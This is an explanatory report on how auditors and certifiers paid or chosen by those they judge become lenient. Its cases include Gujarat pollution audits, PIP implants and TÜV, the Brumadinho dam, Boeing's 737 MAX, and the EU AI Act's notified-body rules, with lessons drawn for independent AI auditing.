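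Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, which means roughly one more of every 100 cars that should fail would pass. The effect per rival is small, and the study is not a randomised experiment. But Bennett and colleagues found no such leniency at facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. The effect was also larger for older cars, whose results a mechanic can fake more easily by erasing stored fault codes. A fixed fee and some official monitoring evidently did not stop garages from competing on leniency while customers could still choose their garage. This supports treating assignment as an essential part of the Gujarat package.

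Under the Gujarat scheme, audit firms could still sell consulting to plants, which left one conflict of interest in place. In 2010, 44% of plants in the control group hired a consultant, and consulting cost more on average than an audit. Audit reports under the scheme still became more accurate, so a ban on consulting may matter less when the auditee cannot choose its auditor and someone repeats the measurements.

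### What became of the reform

The pollution board approved a revised audit scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that helped fund the experiment. The scheme called for random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee, and rechecks by academic experts. Its adoption shows that a regulator found it practical, but not that the gains lasted. Duflo and colleagues had measured results over only two years, and they warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

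In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national Environment Audit Rules. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* says they provide for random assignment, certification and a code of conduct. However, Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries may also hire the registered auditors to check their own compliance. If regulators come to rely on those privately commissioned audits, auditors will again have an incentive to favor the companies that pay them. A legal critique, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

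### Payment, familiarity and training

Who pays for a judgment can affect it even when the judgment is public. Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it switched to charging issuers too. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched and no different afterwards.

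Using Moody's as the benchmark rules out a general improvement in bonds as the cause of the rise in S&P's ratings. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer around $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. One explanation is that issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired. AI developers could similarly argue for choosing evaluators they trust with unreleased models, but this argument supports giving auditors access, which a law can require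 without letting developers choose the auditors.

Charging the users of a rating does not remove conflicts of interest either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that investor-paid ratings are likely to favour the positions those investors hold. A central pool avoids both conflicts only if its administrator has no stake in the result.

Factory audits let researchers compare the effect of payment with other influences. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory over time. The company told them that it assigned staff mainly by language and availability. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per visit.

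Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer of the goods paid. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses found about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Auditors with longer service also found more violations, though the gains diminished over time. A graduate degree made no clear difference. All-male teams found fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams.

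Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so auditors who reported more violations could have been stricter rather than more accurate. The results still suggest that rules for AI auditors should not treat academic credentials as a substitute for training in auditing. They also support rotating the individuals on an audit team, even when the audit firm stays the same.

The effects of payment on bond ratings and factory audits are much smaller than the change in Gujarat. The measures are not directly comparable, but the rating agencies and factory auditors probably faced more constraints. Investors could compare S&P's ratings with Moody's, and buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. In Gujarat, plants chose the auditor, bargained over the price and faced almost no checks on the result.

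### Whether reputation can replace these rules

Defenders of auditors and rating agencies that are paid by those they judge argue that reputation keeps them honest. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises the argument for rating agencies, which is that their business depends so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee is worth risking it. DeAngelo makes a similar argument about large audit firms. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), critics doubt that the fear of losing a reputation is enough to keep agencies honest when the issuer pays.

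The back-checks in Gujarat provided a rare direct test of each auditor's accuracy. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) had enough data to assess 17 of the 45 audit firms when plants hired them. Fifteen appeared to under-report pollution, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. The other two showed no significant bias.

An audit firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms the difference could be due to chance. Plants that hired the more accurate firm also faced 22% fewer costly penalties, after allowing for their past pollution. Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to signal to the regulator that they would comply, while most dirty plants bought lenient reports.

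Reputation therefore supported a niche for honest auditors but did not make the market as a whole honest. Its effect also depended on a regulator that could tell good auditors from bad ones, and the board inspected about 80% of the plants itself each year. In New York, a reputation for leniency helped garages attract drivers who wanted to pass. An AI developer with a sound product might pay more for a strict auditor, but the developers that most need a strict auditor have the least reason to hire one.

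### How much of the remedy works for AI

This remedy suited pollution audits well. An engineering college could cheaply remeasure a plant's pollution within days and compare the result with a numerical limit, and more certified audit firms wanted to join the scheme than it had plants to assign. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

Evaluators can recheck some claims about AI in much the same way. If an auditor reports that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with building a weapon, a second evaluator can repeat the test, provided the developer keeps the same version available and grants the same access. If enough audits used a fixed pass mark, a regulator could also look for scores bunched just above it.

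There is no such number for whether a developer's security is adequate or its incident procedure works, and two honest experts may disagree. A back-check can still establish whether the auditor did the work, because a second team could reopen the same logs and ask staff whether the interviews in the auditor's file took place.

Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to transfer to AI. If accuracy can only be measured against another auditor's opinion, a bonus rewards auditors for guessing that opinion. The bonus makes more sense where the right answer is known, as when a tester has planted a flaw. Sample size is another obstacle. The Gujarat formula averaged the differences for nine air and water pollutants across each auditor's back-checks, whereas a firm that audits two frontier developers a year would produce too few results to separate bias from bad luck.

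Random assignment is much less effective when only three or four firms can do the work, since a developer can guess which one it will get and try to win favour with all of them. A regulator could also take the choice away from the developer by appointing the auditor directly for a fixed term and forbidding the developer to dismiss it. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor would. Longer terms increase familiarity between auditor and developer, so the appointing body would also need to rotate members of the audit team.

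Some proposals for AI auditing include the pooled fee, which requires neither a numerical limit nor a large supply of auditors. The fee is hard to set, however, because the work of auditing an AI developer varies widely and has no settled rate. In Gujarat, the researchers could estimate the cost of a proper audit from standard sampling charges. A fee set too low would recreate the incentive to skip tests.

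None of these measures would make a developer fix the faults an auditor reports. Plants in Gujarat that slightly exceeded the pollution limit faced few serious penalties and changed little. In both groups, about three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, although the official penalty was closure. Duflo and colleagues suspected that especially dirty plants were among them. An AI developer could likewise avoid scrutiny if it were allowed to decline an audit.

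## PIP breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

Before selling breast implants in the European Union, a company must undergo an audit and get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess and certify products. The company may choose any notified body in any member state that covers its type of product, and it pays the fee. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer founded in 1991, chose TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. From 2001 to 2010, PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone, which cost far less than the medical grade, and TÜV continued to certify the company throughout that period.

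### What TÜV examined at PIP

TÜV's main task under the EU's medical devices directive was to assess PIP's quality system, the procedures a factory uses to control its materials, production and final checks. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also reviewed a design file describing the finished implant. TÜV accepted the file, which named an approved medical gel, but PIP then used a different gel in much of its production.

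TÜV's auditors visited the company eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, always with advance notice, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). In those ten years they never inspected its business records or had an implant examined. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told police that his staff hid the evidence of the industrial gel before TÜV arrived.

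The purchase records would have been harder to hide. A factory that fills 100,000 implants a year with about 300 grams of gel each would need some 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices from the approved supplier cover only 10 tonnes, the rest came from somewhere else. An auditor can do this calculation in an afternoon without knowing any chemistry.

The US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's plant in 2000 and listed 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. Its inspectors were looking at saline implants and did not discover the gel fraud. The fraud came to light in March 2010, after French surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. Inspectors from the French medical products agency found containers of industrial silicone at the plant, and the agency suspended sales of the implants that month. PIP went into liquidation.

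About 300,000 women had received the implants, including about 30,000 in France, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). A British expert group led by the National Health Service's medical director concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

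As far as the courts have established, TÜV did not know about the gel, whereas Andersen knew about errors in Enron's accounts and signed them anyway. In DeAngelo's terms, TÜV had almost no chance of finding the fault, so its willingness to report one was never tested. The payment arrangement may still be partly to blame, because a manufacturer that picks its own certifier can prefer one that announces its inspections in advance and does not check invoices.

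### What a certifier owes to patients

PIP was insolvent, so TÜV was the obvious party left for the women to sue. Suing TÜV was difficult because they had no contract with it.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required of a notified body. According to the EU court's press summary, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. If it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary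 to fulfil its obligations.

The judges also held that the role of notified bodies in this procedure is to protect the people who end up using the devices. They left it to national law to decide when a negligent body must compensate those people, provided that national rules treat such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and do not make them practically impossible. In *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*, the barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) read the ruling as returning the question of liability to the national courts. Some press reports wrongly said that the court had cleared TÜV.

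A certifier's duty to act on warning signs can require it to check a manufacturer's invoices, but it is unlikely to find those signs if it never checks the invoices. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing showed that TÜV had received such a warning. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle owe damages to patients if it breaches its duties.

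French courts issued conflicting rulings on TÜV's liability. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it, as the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* explains. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. In January 2017 the Toulon court ruled against TÜV again, in a separate case, and ordered it to pay €60 million in provisional compensation to 20,000 women, or €3,000 each. France's highest civil court annulled the 2015 reversal in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found in May 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. Litigation over individual claims continued after that.

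There is a reasonable case against making certifiers pay for every fraud they miss. If all 300,000 women had won the sum Schmitt asked for, the bill would have been €12 billion, more than four times TÜV Rheinland's revenue in 2024. Few firms would certify implants on those terms, and those that did would raise their fees to cover the risk. But a certifier with no liability to patients risks little more than its reputation by skipping a check, and PIP's customers had no way to judge TÜV's work beforehand. Making certifiers liable only for negligence is a compromise, but it helps only if the law clearly specifies which checks a competent certifier would have made.

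### Stricter certifiers, and fewer of them

The European Commission started to tighten the system in 2013, after the PIP scandal and after journalists found certifiers willing to approve a fictitious hip implant. Most of the changes are now in the Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the directive in May 2021.

Some of the changes concern who may act as a notified body. Under the directive, each country vetted its own notified bodies, but their certificates were valid across the EU, so one lenient authority could let unsafe products into every member state. Now the national authority examines each applicant alongside a joint team, normally one Commission expert and two experts from other countries. The authority must check each body every year, and the joint team returns every few years for a complete reassessment.

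Other changes concern the body's work at the factory, and several seem to address what TÜV had left out. The body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. During the unannounced visit, it must test samples from production or from the market. For the riskiest devices, it also checks, where appropriate, that the quantity of material the factory made or bought matches the number of finished devices.

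The regulation also makes auditor shopping harder. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must tell a new one about any earlier refusal. A second body that knows about the refusal has reason to examine the product more closely, though it may still be more lenient than the first.

It is uncertain how much safer the reforms have made implants. The EU applied them to all manufacturers, so there is no control group like the one in Gujarat, and nobody routinely back-checks a notified body's measurements.

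The loss of certification capacity is easier to see. Europe had around 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012, but only about 20 were designated under the new regulation when it took effect. Some of the departures probably raised average quality, as the exit of small American audit firms did after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the remaining bodies could not keep up with demand. By October 2022, they had received about 8,100 applications for certificates under the new rules and had issued about 2,000.

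The number of notified bodies had recovered to 51 by December 2025, with 19 for diagnostic tests under a sister regulation (European Commission, 2025). Meanwhile, the EU had extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk, fearing that hospitals would run short of devices. Manufacturers can therefore keep selling many products on certificates issued under the old rules, which failed in the PIP case.

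The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would loosen parts of the regime. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German certifiers' association, warns that it would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association's members, including TÜV Rheinland, sell those audits, so it has a financial interest in keeping them. Still, dropping them would be strange given how PIP exploited advance notice. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and TÜV-Verband objected the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk.

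### What the AI Act asks of notified bodies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses notified bodies to assess some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Its separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not require a notified body's certificate.

Article 31 of the AI Act, reproduced with this year's amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the conditions for becoming a notified body. The body must be independent of the developer it assesses, that developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI, or do consultancy or other work that could conflict with their independent judgment. These rules would have barred Andersen from helping to build what it audited. They don't address a body's incentive to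 keep the developer as a paying client, and they set no cooling-off period for an assessor who wants a job with the developer.

The notified body needs permanent access to enough staff who know the relevant kinds of AI, the data and computing involved, and the legal requirements. It may subcontract work only if the developer agrees and the subcontractor meets the same conditions. It remains fully responsible for the result, and it needs enough expertise of its own to judge the subcontractor's work. This last condition matters in AI because a traditional certifier will be tempted to buy testing from a specialist laboratory and accept the results without checking them.

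A notified body must also carry liability insurance, unless its member state takes on the liability. This insurance may provide money to pay a claim, but after Schmitt, whether an injured person has a claim probably depends on the country where they sue.

Under the AI Act, each member state names an authority to assess, designate and monitor its notified bodies, and the authority may leave the assessment and monitoring to the national accreditation body. Other member states and the Commission have two weeks to object to a designation if the applicant is accredited, and two months if it isn't. The Commission can investigate doubts about a body's competence and can ultimately suspend or withdraw its designation. The Act omits the joint team of outside experts found in the medical device rules, so the EU is again relying largely on each country to vet its own certifiers.

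The AI Act's assessment procedure requires a closer examination of the product than TÜV carried out at PIP. The notified body reviews the developer's quality system and technical documentation, and it gets access to the training and testing data. If it is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it must run its own. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

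The checks after certification are weaker. The notified body must audit the quality system periodically and may retest the AI system during these audits, but the AI Act does not require surprise visits. The old medical devices directive also said that notified bodies "may" visit unannounced, and the judges in Schmitt found no general duty to do so. A court could read the AI Act's optional retests the same way.

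### Which developers may assess themselves

Notified bodies will never assess most high-risk AI. The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the developer has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
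| Listed uses in hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the first two rows and 2 August 2027 for the third. The EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities and assessment systems in time. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from most of the rules until their developers significantly change the design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

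A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the EU officially recognises as a way to meet a legal requirement. A developer of biometric AI that has applied such standards in full may choose to assess itself. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), and it covers quality management systems. If the others are still missing in December 2027, biometric developers will generally need a notified body. As the standards appear, more developers will be able to assess themselves.

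The exemption for hiring, credit and the other listed uses is harder to defend on grounds of risk. A biased hiring tool can do as much damage as a faulty emotion detector, and the people it rejects are no more able to inspect it. The argument for self-assessment is partly practical, since few organisations could have audited these systems when the Act was written, and a mandatory certificate from an incompetent auditor provides little assurance. National authorities can still investigate a system after it goes on sale.

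The rules for AI inside products depend on the product. Most diagnostic software already needs a notified body under the medical device rules, and that body will check the AI requirements as part of the same assessment. The 2026 regulation removed machinery from this arrangement and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The medical device proposal would also amend the AI Act's list of products (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). If medical devices moved to the same part of the list as machinery, most of the AI Act would no longer apply to them directly.

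### Choosing the assessor, and finding enough of them

A developer that needs a notified body usually picks and pays it, as PIP did. The 2026 regulation makes one exception, for systems supervised by the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with AI in the very largest online platforms. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the developer applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly.

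This is a step towards the Gujarat scheme, because the certifier's next assignment depends more on the Commission's opinion of it than on the developer's. But the developer still pays the certifier directly, and no one has to repeat the certifier's tests. The exception will also cover few cases at first, because it excludes AI in regulated products. That leaves mainly biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition tool that a company builds on its own model.

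A shortage of notified bodies may be the more immediate problem. The rules on designating them have applied since August 2025. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced that the Dutch accreditation council had made it the first body accredited to assess biometric AI under the Act. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification group, obtained temporary accreditation from the same council in March. Accreditation supports an application to become a notified body, but a national authority must still designate the applicant.

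In October BSI also launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). Voluntary schemes give certifiers practice before the law requires their work. They also add to the income that a certifier could lose by refusing a regular customer.

The EU has tried to avoid another bottleneck by drawing on the bodies that already certify products. A medical device certifier can assess the AI in a device under its existing designation if the authority that designated it had checked its independence and competence against the AI Act's conditions. The certifier must apply for its own AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, and a single application can cover both laws where the product rules allow it. The rules for AI in products take effect about six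 months after that deadline, but designation under the medical device rules has often taken well over a year. Certifiers that apply on the last day could therefore still be waiting for designation when developers need them.

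## Safety approvals under commercial pressure at Brumadinho and Boeing

TÜV Rheinland certified PIP without knowing about the industrial gel. In two later disasters, some of the people responsible for safety approvals knew enough to object. One involved a Brazilian mining dam that had been declared stable in 2018 by outside auditors hired by the mine's owner. The other involved the Boeing 737 MAX, parts of which Boeing's own engineers had approved on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

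### The dam and its safety factor

Dam I at the Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine, near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho, held about 12 million cubic metres of tailings, the wet waste from processing ore. The mining company Vale had been responsible for it since 2003. Since 1976, the dam's operators had raised its wall in stages to 86 metres, building each new level over the waste behind the previous one, a cheap but risky method.

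The main danger was liquefaction, in which wet, loose material suddenly loses its strength and flows. An outside auditor recommended in 2003 that Vale study this risk, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*.

Brazilian mine owners must regularly file a declaration of stability for each tailings dam with the state environmental agency and the national mining agency. The owner hires an outside firm to inspect the dam, review the calculations and sign the declaration. A negative declaration can lead to an evacuation and a halt to mining.

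A dam's factor of safety is the strength available to hold it in place divided by the load pushing it to fail. At 1.0 the dam is on the point of failing. Engineers want a margin above that because they can't measure the strength of old tailings precisely.

In November 2017 two consultancies, Potamos and a Brazilian subsidiary of the German company TÜV SÜD, were studying the dam's risks for Vale. TÜV SÜD is separate from TÜV Rheinland. The indictment by the state prosecutors, the Ministério Público do Estado de Minas Gerais, sets out the consultancies' results.

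| Type of failure | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal erosion | about 1 in 5,000 a year | at most 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Start of liquefaction | safety factor of 1.06 | at least 1.3 |
| Spread of liquefaction once started | safety factor of 0.39 | at least 1.1 |

Vale's own panel of international experts recommended the minimum of 1.3 and warned the company that 1.06 was far below it.

### How Vale changed its auditors

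Most of what follows comes from the same indictment, and no criminal court has yet given a verdict on its allegations.

Vale's staff pressed Potamos to change its method so that the dam would pass. Maria Regina Moretti, a specialist at Potamos, told investigators that she refused to alter the strength figure because she had no new data, and that she would not have certified the dam. Potamos also warned that Vale's preferred remedy, long drains combined with digging out the tailings, would not make the dam safe in the short term. In April 2018, TÜV SÜD replaced Potamos in the liquefaction study.

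A third firm, Tractebel, was the dam's official auditor and had signed positive declarations in August 2017 and March 2018. The prosecutors say that Vale gave Tractebel only older studies for the second declaration, with safety factors above 1.3, and withheld the result of 1.06. In May, Tractebel's engineers noticed the new drains and heard informally about a recent safety factor of 1.09. In June, they learned that drilling one of the drains had caused internal erosion, and they asked Vale for more information. Vale then removed the dam from Tractebel's contract, which ran until 2020. Tractebel's project manager wrote that the reason was a disagreement over the liquefaction criteria, while a Vale engineer called the removal a joint decision.

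This is auditor shopping, though it differs somewhat from what the press first described. Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam* reported in 2019 that Tractebel had refused to certify the dam, and BBC's *Brazil dam* reported that two firms had refused and been dismissed. According to the more detailed indictment, Moretti's firm was a consultant that never had to sign, and Tractebel lost the job before it had to decide whether to sign. A rule requiring companies to disclose refusals would therefore have missed both changes of firm. American public companies are under a broader rule that requires them to report an auditor's departure and describe any recent disagreements with that auditor.

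TÜV SÜD calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for the dam. On 13 May 2018 one of its coordinators, Makoto Namba, emailed colleagues that the dam would probably fall short of 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the stability declaration, and all work at the mine would have to stop. He expected Vale to pressure them and ask whether they would sign anyway. Another email two days later, in a translation published by Fox News (2019), said the results "leave us in a very vulnerable position".

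TÜV SÜD signed positive declarations in June and September. It earned far more from consulting for Vale than from auditing, and in June Vale expanded one of the consulting contracts to pay for more work on liquefaction. The contract for the September audit came only four days before the declaration, when TÜV SÜD had already visited the dam and drafted its report.

### A lower pass mark

TÜV SÜD disclosed its result of 1.09 but compared it with a minimum of 1.05 instead of 1.3, citing a 2015 paper by the engineers Ben Leshchinsky and Spencer Ambauen. The paper compares methods of calculating the stability of slopes and proposes no such minimum. Leshchinsky told the Wall Street Journal that he was perplexed that anyone could read it that way. According to the Ministério Público do Estado de Minas Gerais, TÜV SÜD kept the 1.3 minimum in the same period for other Vale dams, all of which met it.

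TÜV SÜD says that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. The indictment bases the 1.3 figure mainly on international practice and the advice of Vale's panel, so the firm may have had some legal discretion. Such discretion would not explain why it used the lower figure for a dam that failed the usual test. After the collapse, TÜV SÜD also said that the declaration described the dam's condition at the time the document was sent to Vale.

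The full audit report went to the state environmental agency. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) lists the result of 1.09 and several monitoring problems, including that the inclinometers, which measure ground movement, had not been correctly installed. Officials could have questioned the narrow margin if they had read the whole report, but not if they had seen only the declaration that the dam was stable.

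### The collapse and the court cases

The dam liquefied and collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people. Bereaved families count 272 because two of the women were pregnant. That March, TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams because the calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters", as the BBC reported.

State prosecutors charged 11 people from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD with homicide, and both companies with environmental crimes. The criminal trial began in February 2026, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a legal non-profit that supports the victims. In June, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice considered requests that could void the case, according to Costa's *Brumadinho* (2026).

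In Munich, about 1,500 claimants are suing TÜV SÜD for around €600 million. The court is examining whether the German parent company is responsible for what happened in Brazil. KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026) reports that the technical reports the court ordered had not arrived by late November. Hearings resumed on 2 December. According to Knauth's *Unfall* (2026), the claimants' lawyer said that Brazilian staff had shared their doubts with a German engineer, and that the decision to certify came straight afterwards. TÜV SÜD has always denied liability. Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German manager since 2019 but have not charged anyone. They have until January 2029 to do so.

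### How Boeing's engineers approve Boeing's designs

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner, and each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate. The law lets the FAA delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, mainly because the people who best understand a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it. Cost is another reason. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

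The manufacturer first submits plans that list the safety rules and explain how it will show that the design meets them. The FAA makes some findings of compliance itself and delegates others. For a delegated finding, an authorised Boeing engineer reviews the tests and calculations and signs on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority in the years around the MAX's approval, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

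Until 2009 the FAA appointed these engineers individually and dealt with them directly. Under the system that replaced this, called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing chose the engineers, who reported to Boeing managers, and it controlled much of their contact with the FAA. Boeing paid them under both systems.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

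In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. It could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, do so repeatedly, and act on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing did not fully update the safety documents it had given the FAA.

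Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. An engineer authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

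Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. Several authorised engineers knew about this test, but none told the FAA.

In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Some FAA flight-test staff later learned that MCAS had been changed to operate at low speed, but the group that set the training requirements did not. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived that group. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change either.

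Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded later in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

### Pressure on the approvers

Boeing had evidence of the pressure before either crash, from a November 2016 survey of about 500 of its authorised employees. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such worry weakens a safeguard that relies on employees speaking up. The survey measured perceptions across all of Boeing's airliners, so it can't show how often pressure changed a decision or whether it affected MCAS.

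The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the survey's results in its final report on the MAX in September 2020. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and its Republicans did not endorse it. The majority blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, faulty assumptions about pilots, concealment of information from the FAA, and conflicts of interest among the authorised engineers. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

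### Reform and the return of delegated checks

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a large manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf. Those people may contact the FAA directly, and the Act allows fines for managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move an aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate approval of a new critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

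An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish an engineer through pay and the rankings used to decide furloughs.

A month earlier, a panel covering an unused door had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and said it would consider moving some of Boeing's delegated checks to an independent third party. It kept Boeing's role in approving designs and renewed it in 2025 for three years.

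The FAA had already taken back the final checks on finished aircraft from Boeing, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA and Boeing began doing the checks in alternate weeks in September 2025 and reached similar findings. In July 2026 the FAA returned all of these checks to Boeing, after what Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, describes as an eight-month safety review. By then, the production limit had risen to 47 a month. In October the FAA cleared the largest MAX model, the MAX 10 (OPB, 2026, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*).

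The alternating weeks resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, but they are a weaker test. The FAA and Boeing inspected different aircraft, and Boeing's staff knew that the FAA would compare the results. The comparison suggests that Boeing can inspect as strictly as the FAA, but not that it will keep doing so once the comparison ends.

### Expertise against independence

Brumadinho relied on outside firms for safety approvals and Boeing relied on employees, but the dam's auditors also differed in how closely they were tied to Vale. Tractebel was independent enough to ask awkward questions, but it depended on Vale for its data and signed in March 2018 on the basis of old studies. TÜV SÜD was also Vale's consultant and had a geologist reporting on daily work at the dam, so it knew the dam thoroughly but had an insider's reasons to keep quiet about problems.

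Boeing's engineers had better access than any outside auditor would have had. Outsiders might not have feared a poor pay review, but a firm that Boeing hired could have lost its contract, and Boeing could have withheld the 2012 test from it. In both cases, the company under review had too much control over who did the checking and what information reached the regulator. The same problem can arise for evaluators who work inside AI companies.

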